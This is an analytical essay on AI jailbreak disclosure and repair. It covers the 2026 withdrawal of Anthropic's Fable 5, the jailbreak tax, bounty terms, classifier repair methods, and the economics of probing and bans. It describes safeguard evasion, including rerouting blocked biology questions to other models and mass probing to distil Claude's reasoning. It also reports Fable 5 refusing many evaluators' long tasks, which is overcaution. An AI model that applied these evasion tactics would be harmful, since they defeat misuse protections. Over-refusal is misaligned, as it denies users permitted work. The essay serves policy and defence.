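Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and that the government hadn't objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), people familiar with the matter said the report showed how to jailbreak the model and reach capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

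Two accounts of Friday, 12 June differ in emphasis but could both be true. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

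Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

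The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, together with a new channel for reporting jailbreaks.

### The case for and against the suspension

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models, and several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of the exploit. If these results are right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published afterwards.

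Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Moussouris doesn't work for Anthropic, but the company shared the report with her.

The government worried more about the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level should go through the administration first so that the government could harden its own systems. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming even if people have only used it to get trivial output, because they might also use it to get something dangerous.

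A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source said the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic could have paused access on Friday afternoon, but it probably couldn't have fixed the problem by then, since its new classifier wasn't ready until late June. Anthropic's explanation is that it had seen no evidence of a harmful result.

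The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side, but it covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to find. Suppose they had found five vulnerabilities, drawn at random from everything the technique could uncover, and weaker models could find all five. The 95% upper bound on the share that only Fable 5 could find would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%.$$

Tests on a few easy vulnerabilities can't show that the same technique would fail on hard ones. Anthropic may have tested hard ones too, since it states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes only the tests on Amazon's examples. In the post, Anthropic doesn't identify the vulnerabilities or report how many attempts each model made or how much help it had finding them.

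Anthropic's description of the bypass is also a little generous. The company calls the behaviour a borderline case within the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. That fits the search for simple vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in a more dangerous category, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It seems the classifiers should have stopped code that demonstrates an exploit. Anthropic's statement on the night of the suspension mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit, which appeared in its account of 30 June.

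So the safeguard can have failed without the failure mattering much. Amazon was right to report the jailbreak, and Anthropic was probably right that it gave attackers little. The published evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Anthropic was judging its own product, the directive gave no specifics, the press got the government's reasons from unnamed people, and Amazon said it doesn't share details of such discussions.

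Anthropic reports one outside check, by researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It says they tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that the centre also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't say that. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July doesn't settle the matter either, because FAR.AI tested the model after the repair and was looking for something much broader than what Amazon found.

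A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, makes this point about high-risk domains and cites Fable 5 as an example of the consequences, though it calls the jailbreak "alleged". An attacker who wants to break into one hospital needs only one vulnerability in its software.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

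An attacker gains from a jailbreak only if the model's answers are still good and better than what the attacker could get without it. If $s_J$ is the chance of completing a task with the jailbroken model, $s_A$ the chance with the best alternative, and $v$ the value of success to the attacker, the jailbreak is worth

$$(s_J - s_A)\,v,$$

less any extra cost of using it. Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding is that $s_J$ and $s_A$ were equal.

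The quality of the answers can suffer because a jailbreak may confuse the model as well as its safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. Grading an answer about a weapon is difficult, so they made models refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were still correct. The tax is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

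$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the original model and $A_J$ the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtains. The tax varied a great deal between jailbreaks and reached 92% in the worst case. At that rate, a model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get about 7% right. An attack success rate would not reveal the problem, because the model had answered instead of refusing.

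By the same formula, the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 carried taxes of 56% and 34%.

Later results suggest the opposite. With blocking switched off, OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 had a jailbreak tax of only 0.7% on cybersecurity tasks, and some of UK AISI's jailbreaks of the same model had no apparent tax.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because Nikolić and colleagues compared a range of known methods, while OpenAI reported the best result of a very large search. A serious attacker would keep looking for a method with a low tax, so the lowest tax matters more than the average. Treating the tax as a safeguard would be a mistake, because a developer doesn't control it and a better jailbreak can remove it.

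The tax matters more when the attacker can't check the answers. In the worse of the two results for Opus 4, accuracy fell from 74% to 32%. If those figures held on a real project, an attacker who could test each answer, as with most code, would need an average of 3.1 tries per correct answer instead of 1.3, which is a nuisance. An attacker who couldn't test anything until the end of a ten-step project, as might happen in biology, would get every step right about once in 80,000 attempts, compared with once in 20 using the model without the jailbreak.

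The alternatives to a jailbreak are improving too. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026 that anyone can download and modify. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser vulnerabilities, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found it could still do most of its normal tasks.

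On that benchmark, a jailbreak tax of 11% would cancel Mythos Preview's advantage. An attacker with a modified copy of GLM-5.3 would then have no reason to jailbreak the Claude model. This is one benchmark and an older Claude model, so Fable 5 may still have capabilities worth protecting. But as models like GLM-5.3 spread, jailbreaks will get lower severity ratings on Anthropic's scale even if nobody fixes them, so a lower rating may mean only that attackers have found what they need elsewhere.

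### When nobody agrees on the scale

The suspension shows how much damage a finding can do when the parties have no common way to judge how serious it is. Amazon hasn't said what its research cost, but it reported the result two days after the launch. Anthropic then lost its best general model for about 18 days. That is $49 million of sales for every $1 billion a year that customers spent on Fable 5, although some of them will have paid for another Claude model instead. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models they worked on. Customers also got a classifier that interrupts more of their ordinary coding in order to block a behaviour that Anthropic considers harmless.

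The most useful missing information was how eight other models handled Amazon's examples. Testing this takes little time or money compared with withdrawing a product. Anthropic already said on the day of the directive that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked for a comparison with other models before they acted. It might not have changed their minds, because they were worried about what else the model could do. But the argument would then have been about harder vulnerabilities, which somebody could have tested.

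A severity scale can also help a developer dismiss a serious jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak found to add no capability gets no further consideration, and Anthropic is the party best placed to make that finding. The safeguards themselves make it hard for outsiders to check. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt. Testers need to see what the model does without its safeguards to measure how much capability a jailbreak adds.

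Resilient Cyber would have an independent body manage the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that already maintains well-known lists of software risks. That would address the suspicion that developers write the rules to suit themselves. The reviewers would still need the jailbreak and a version of the model without safeguards, and only the developer can supply that version.

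## From a reported jailbreak to a repaired safeguard

A jailbreak can't improve a safeguard until its finder tells the developer. The developer then has to reproduce the attack, work out which other attacks resemble it, retrain or adjust the safeguards, and check that the repair works. Other companies may need the same warning. A finding can lose most of its value at any of these steps, and some findings never reach anyone who could act on them.

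### Where a report can go

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reviewed the channels open to outsiders in AI Frontiers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Their account of five developers' terms comes to this:

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Pay | Confidentiality | Who grades severity |
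|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons bounty, for accepted applicants | Yes | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | OpenAI, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bounty, for accepted applicants | Yes | Covers every jailbreak, even after repair, unless Anthropic consents | Anthropic, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic (cyber) | Open to anyone, for Fable 5 only | No | No agreement to sign; finders coordinate publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
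| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No | None described | None described |
| Meta | None | No | None described | None described |
| xAI | Email address | No | None described | None described |

Researchers have no safe official way to report a biological or chemical jailbreak if the weapons bounty programs reject them or they won't sign the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they had to contact people they knew inside the companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. The two also tried Google's feedback options but found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

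Companies pay well for reports of ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes one such programme. Similar programmes at Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks. It can be hard to tell which flaws a programme covers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme and sends content violations elsewhere. Many of the researchers they consulted didn't know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

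All of this is difficult to check from outside. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) note in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* that there is little documentation of how AI vendors define and communicate their disclosure policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a stake, because both look for jailbreaks and would like to publish more of what they find. But they quote the confidentiality terms they object to from the companies' own programmes.

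They also complain that developers grade the reports themselves. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers before release, reports that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

### Reasons for secrecy

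Anyone who learns of a jailbreak before the developer repairs it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to confidentiality agreements that never expire. Under older norms in software security, a finder said nothing publicly for a few months while the vendor worked on a repair, but could privately warn others affected by the same flaw.

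There is also good reason to keep a jailbreak from the public after one developer has fixed it, because the method may still work on other models. FAR.AI, for example, broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with combinations of mostly published methods. The same risk is an equally good reason to tell other developers about the jailbreak, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the bounty agreements leave unclear whether a participant may do that. The agreements may therefore protect one company's model while its competitors' models remain exposed to the same attack.

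Anthropic's cyber channel shows that a developer can accept reports on looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the channel just after the government had forced Fable 5 off the market. The timing supports their explanation, but the subject matter also differs. A leaked toxin recipe stays dangerous longer than a software flaw found by a jailbroken model, because the software company can patch the flaw.

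Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some companies ignore reports for fear of liability, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue for negligence. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive since 2024. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point to OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability, which the company later walked back. This is weak evidence that companies ignore reports, since OpenAI is one of the two companies that do accept them.

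Google says it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The disagreement depends partly on how much a developer can learn from one report, which researchers have measured.

### Legal protection for testers

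A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish or sue people who test its product in good faith, usually if they harm no real users and give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover such attempts, because standard security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

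Monitoring systems also can't tell a tester outside any programme from a criminal, so the tester could lose access halfway through a search for a jailbreak. The developer would then miss a report it would have received for free.

The bounty host HackerOne has long supported stronger legal protection for independent researchers, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. But a company's promise can't settle every legal question. Longpre and colleagues note that when a model produces child sexual abuse material, even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems they surveyed offer guidance on this. They call safe harbours "essential" and acknowledge that a better reporting tool leaves the liability questions open.

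### One report for everyone

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, and let them warn governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their grading standards and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Bounties should run all year and cover more kinds of harm, and developers should regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and repairs.

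One medium-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check who the finder is, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at once. All of them would keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited time while the developers worked on repairs. The finder could then publish and would receive a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it receives, how serious they are, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

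The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has done much the same for software since 1988. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, describes earlier talks about a pilot "Disclosure Coordination Center" for AI.

A clearinghouse would hold details of jailbreaks that still work, so criminals would have a strong reason to break into it. It would also need a rule for when a jailbreak counts as fixed. A software vendor can usually remove the faulty code, but an AI developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. If the person who reported it then published even a general description of the method, that would help others find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's deadline at least prevents a developer from delaying publication indefinitely by never declaring the repair complete.

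FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is designed to send flaw reports to many recipients without storing them. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool gives guidance on where to report it and stops. Otherwise, the tool shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can fill up to 30. The tool then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who receives it.

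Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive the tool's reports when it launched in July 2026. The tool is connected to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the reports they receive and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue the identification numbers that security staff use to track software flaws. Longpre and colleagues consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about the design, but don't list anyone from xAI. They leave it to future research to determine whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

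### Making the attack work again

A developer that can't reproduce a jailbreak can't tell whether a repair has stopped it. It may be unable to reproduce one because the report doesn't identify the product precisely enough. "Claude" covers several families of models, each with versions and modes, and people reach them through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's software. The safeguards may differ between these. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box.

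A model's answers also vary between runs. If a jailbreak works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a developer needs $n$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, where $n$ comes from the equation behind the rule of three, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. That is 3 attempts for a jailbreak that works three times in four, and 29 for one that works one time in ten. A developer that stopped after ten attempts at the second jailbreak would have a 35% chance of dismissing a real finding.

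For this reason Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears. A finder who writes "4 successes in 40 attempts" gives the developer the estimate of $p$ it needs. OpenAI's programme for software flaws similarly pays a multiple of the basic bounty for a high-quality report. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI explains that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when someone could exploit it.

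Developers then have to decide which reported jailbreaks to repair first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on several harmful requests. It then tried the attack on long hacking tasks, because it most wanted to stop jailbreaks that keep working over hundreds of steps. A narrow jailbreak could therefore be a lower priority for repair even if it was reproducible.

### From one example to a thousand

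The simplest repair is to block the reported prompt, but an attacker can get around that by changing a few words. To block similar prompts too, the developer has to teach a classifier what they have in common, usually from very few examples.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way to repair a safeguard after a reported jailbreak. For each attack strategy, they took one successful example and had a language model summarise the strategy and write prompts in the same style for other harmful requests, repeating this until they had 1,000 variants. They then trained a classifier on the variants mixed with harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it refused about as many requests as before.

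The test covered six published strategies and three models: GPT-4o and two small models that anyone could download. Some test attacks applied the example's strategy to new harmful requests. Others used a variant of the strategy that was new to the classifier, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a method after a repair.

Given one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for attacks using modified ones. Most of the benefit came from training on variants of the examples. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained on repeated copies of the original example, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on 1,000 variants of each strategy.

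Peng and colleagues also tried text filters, which block prompts that match a written pattern. Filters built from one example cut the success of the same strategies more than 15-fold. Their protection weakened much more than the classifier's when the strategy changed, presumably because filters respond to wording. A developer that retested only the reported strategies might have thought the filters were nearly as good a repair as the classifier.

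The smaller reduction matters a good deal against a persistent attacker. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the repair, and afterward the same strategy worked 0.2% of the time and a modified one 3.2%. In 100 independent attempts, the attacker would have an 18% chance of at least one success with the old strategy and a 96% chance with the modified one. The repair would still be worthwhile, because 100 attempts give monitoring many more chances to catch the account than one or two do.

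The experiment was easier for the defender than real life. The modified attacks were variants of strategies the classifier had already seen, so they don't show how well it would block a new kind of attack. The researchers also chose the attacks in advance, and nobody studied the repaired classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. The harmless conversations used to count false positives came from the same collection as those used in training, so the measured false-positive rate was probably lower than it would be in practice.

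Rapid response also assumes that the developer notices a jailbreak soon after someone uses it, and that the first few uses do little harm. Peng and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause a catastrophe. It suits harms that take an attacker many exchanges, because the developer can repair the safeguard before the attacker finishes.

### Repairs under working conditions

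Later researchers have tried to make these repairs faster and more automatic. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike any it has seen and learns from them. In the paper's tests, it usually reached its best performance against a new attack after two rounds of adjustment, but more complex attacks took more rounds, and the slowest case took 38.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that has updated a commercial classifier since April 2026. The classifier belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese company that employs some of the researchers. Previously its staff took between a few days and two weeks to deal with each new threat, and could manage three or four a month. The new system works like this:

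1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. A second stage checks the labels and adjusts the mixture towards the kind of mistake the current classifier makes, whether it misses attacks or blocks harmless requests.
4. The system retrains the classifier, diagnoses what it still gets wrong and repeats a step if necessary.

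The harmless half of the examples teaches the classifier not to block everything in an unfamiliar style, which would otherwise be the quickest way for it to learn to catch a new attack. For a new jailbreak technique, 20% to 30% of the harmless examples are deliberately difficult, and the rest are ordinary requests in the new style.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate is 68% to nearly 100%. Sangfor itself also decided when a threat counted as closed. Ming and colleagues compare the classifier with others on six threats, all of which it had already been updated for.

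*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several AI agents to look up each request and response in collections of known attacks and harmful material, which the system keeps expanding. It detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten known jailbreaks, and Chang and colleagues report that it adapts quickly to new ones. Ming and colleagues are sceptical of methods that rely on stored attacks, because these methods must encounter an attack before they can store it and then cope poorly with variations. The two teams used different attacks, so we can't resolve the disagreement by comparing their figures.

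These results weaken Google's conclusion more than its premise. A developer can block many attacks similar to a known one within a day or so, but it needs examples to do so. Sangfor's staff collect examples from customers, their own red-teamers, recent papers and security forums. A company that doesn't take reports from outsiders loses one of those sources. But none of the three systems shows that a developer can anticipate attacks based on a new idea, and that may well need the long-term work Google describes.

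### Checking the repair

After a repair, the developer can repeat the original attack, try modified versions of it, or have skilled people search for attacks from scratch. Repeating the original attack is the cheapest of these tests and the one developers mostly report.

OpenAI had four private organisations attack GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and says it mitigated all their findings before launch. These mitigations, like OpenAI's repairs against UK AISI's reported jailbreaks and its own best automated attack, cover only attacks it already knew about.

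UK AISI predicted that more red-teaming would find similar jailbreaks. It had good grounds, because earlier repairs hadn't stopped it from finding more. OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring also support the prediction. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. If about a fifth of difficult cyber cases get past the monitors, an attacker who has lost one method may find another without much searching. The model can still refuse some of those requests, so the proportion that gets past every safeguard should be smaller.

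UK AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied for retesting had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers, but doesn't report whether it blocked the universal jailbreak UK AISI had found.

A retest also has to include enough attempts. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time. A program that sends prompts can do this easily, but it is a lot of work for a person who has to go through a long hacking task each time.

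Developers should also check what else the repair blocks, since Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 interrupted ordinary coding more often. A developer that measured only the attack's success rate could reduce it to zero by blocking the whole subject.

### Telling other developers

An attacker blocked by a repaired safeguard can try the same method on another company's model. Of FAR.AI's 500 hand-built candidate jailbreaks, 77% were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 23%, or 115, must have been universal on both. Reporting one of those only to Google would have left it working on Grok.

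The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange information of this kind. How much they exchange is unknown, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for this to be made public. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Confidential exchanges might leave no evidence, so it is unclear how well the agreement is working.

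Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages sharing. The benefits of sharing may also be uneven. None of the same 500 candidates was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have gained little from hearing about them, while Google and xAI would have gained a lot. A company that invests heavily in its safeguards may feel that sharing does its competitors' work for them. It still has some reason to share, because a disaster involving any company's model could lead to restrictions on every company.

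When developers don't share jailbreak reports with each other, finders have to report to each developer themselves. The reporting forms have between 4 and 20 compulsory fields, use different categories and ask for overlapping information, so many finders will presumably submit only one. Finders under a bounty's confidentiality agreement may not be allowed to report the jailbreak to other developers at all.

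### One wording or a whole family

The speed of a repair is easy to measure, but its breadth usually matters more. Suppose a reported jailbreak belongs to a family of similar methods, and that attackers would use the family evenly over the $L$ days the model has left on the market. If the repair takes $d$ days and blocks a share $g$ of the family's use, it prevents a share

$$g\left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

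of the misuse. With 180 days left, a one-day repair that covers 5% of the family prevents about 5% of the misuse. A repair that takes two weeks and covers 90% prevents 83%, nearly 17 times as much.

Speed matters more when many attackers act at once, as they might after someone posts a working prompt online. Most of them would copy the same wording, so blocking it would stop nearly all use of that jailbreak family for a while. A developer can block the wording on the first day while starting on the broader repair. Speed also matters more when one attacker could do great damage in a few days, since a later repair would come too late to prevent it.

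To estimate $g$, the developer has to have skilled people search again for related attacks, because retesting the reported attack would give the same result whether the repair covered 5% of the family or 90%. If the testers need much longer than before to find one, the repair was probably broad. UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that the repairs made between rounds covered too little of what an expert could try next.

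## What attackers learn from probing, and what they give away

Developers can also learn of a jailbreak from someone who never reports it. Every probe gets the attacker a response, even if only a refusal, and leaves the developer a record of what the attacker tried. How much each side learns depends on what the response reveals and on whether the developer keeps the record and can connect it with records of other probes.

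### What a refusal gives away

Information theory measures learning in bits, and one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. If a safeguard blocks a share $p$ of an attacker's probes, finding out whether it blocked the next one is worth an average of

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If the safeguard blocks half of them, that is one bit per probe. If it blocks 99%, it is only 0.08 bits, because the attacker already expected a refusal. The attacker would then need about 12 probes to learn as much as from one probe of the weaker safeguard.

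An attacker learns more from a more detailed refusal message. If four safeguards were equally likely to have stopped a request, naming the one responsible would add two bits, about 25 times the 0.08 bits the attacker learned from the refusal itself. OpenAI showed its contractors this kind of detail for Astra, but through a special interface. Bits don't measure how useful a response is to an attacker, who may want only one harmful answer.

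Uninformative refusals also hurt honest users, who can't tell what to rephrase. Everyone, including attackers, sees a notice when Fable 5 hands a request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. If Anthropic hid the switch, customers would rely on a weaker model's answers without knowing it, and researchers couldn't tell which model they were testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks. The switches appeared only in a separate log, and the evaluators had to make a separate comparison of models using only the tasks Fable 5 had done alone.

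Developers can also slow an attacker down without changing the content of refusals. Daily request limits do this, but many businesses have legitimate reasons to send thousands of requests a day. Identity checks make it harder to start again after a ban, but they also require honest users to hand over personal documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can demand identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Most customers therefore avoid the check, but an attacker can still probe anonymously from a new account until it looks suspicious.

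### The price of a ban

Suppose each blocked probe has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker still has the account after $n$ blocked probes is

$$(1 - 0.01)^n.$$

An attacker who needs 10 probes keeps the account about 90% of the time, compared with 0.7% for one who needs 500.

A search that would almost certainly fail with one account can continue if the attacker can open a new account after each ban. On average, 500 blocked probes lead to five bans, so the search takes about six accounts. If a blocked probe leads to a ban with probability $q$ and a replacement account costs $a$, bans add $qa$ to the price of each blocked probe. With a 1% chance of a ban and an assumed price of $20 per account, that is 20 cents, ten times the two cents per attempt assumed earlier. FAR.AI's prices for a first jailbreak do not include this cost.

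Bans deter more when the developer can connect an attacker's accounts. Suppose half of all bans lead investigators to the attacker's other accounts, and they shut them all down. Each blocked probe then has a 0.5% chance of ending the whole search, so the attacker has only an 8% chance of getting through 500 blocked probes. If one ban in five leads to the other accounts, that chance is 37%.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. Some 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one fully successful attack on those classifiers. The $330 doesn't include the months of work spent developing the attack or the cost of any bans. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

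We can estimate roughly what the exemption was worth. If the safeguards had blocked a tenth of the queries and 1% of those blocks had led to a ban, the search would have used up 660 accounts. At $20 each, those accounts would have cost $13,200, or 40 times the reported fees. At a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the search would also have taken nearly two years on a single account.

Some operators could lose that many accounts and keep operating. Anthropic described a commercial network that resold access to Claude and at one point managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, replacing each one that Anthropic banned. A ban matters to an operator of this size only if it also exposes other accounts.

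### What developers have caught

Developers publish how many accounts they ban but not the chance that a probe leads to a ban, so the 1% above is made up. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many of the banned users had tried a jailbreak.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often honest users are banned by mistake. About 52,000 of the banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 of those bans, or 3.3%. The share of all bans that were mistakes could be higher or lower, because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some honest users probably leave without appealing.

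Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases it knew enough about to study in depth. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic used the results to update its classifiers, so the attackers unintentionally helped to improve the safeguards.

A case from May 2026 shows how much one blocked request can reveal. A classifier stopped someone from getting Claude's help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated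 accounts and shared what it had learned with other AI companies and governments. (It doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.)

The operator was back within days, and within weeks the platform's developer was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developer had also learned from the refusals, and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. An automated check failed if a question that Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. The safeguard therefore kept those questions away from Claude, but the researchers could still ask other models.

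Attackers can sort a single company's models in the same way. Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave only limited, mostly clerical help.

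In the largest test of safeguards in the report, an AI company that Anthropic doesn't name was looking for ways to extract Claude's private reasoning and train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic had a record of the same results, so it could have learned as much from the test as the attacker did. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before the larger campaign began.

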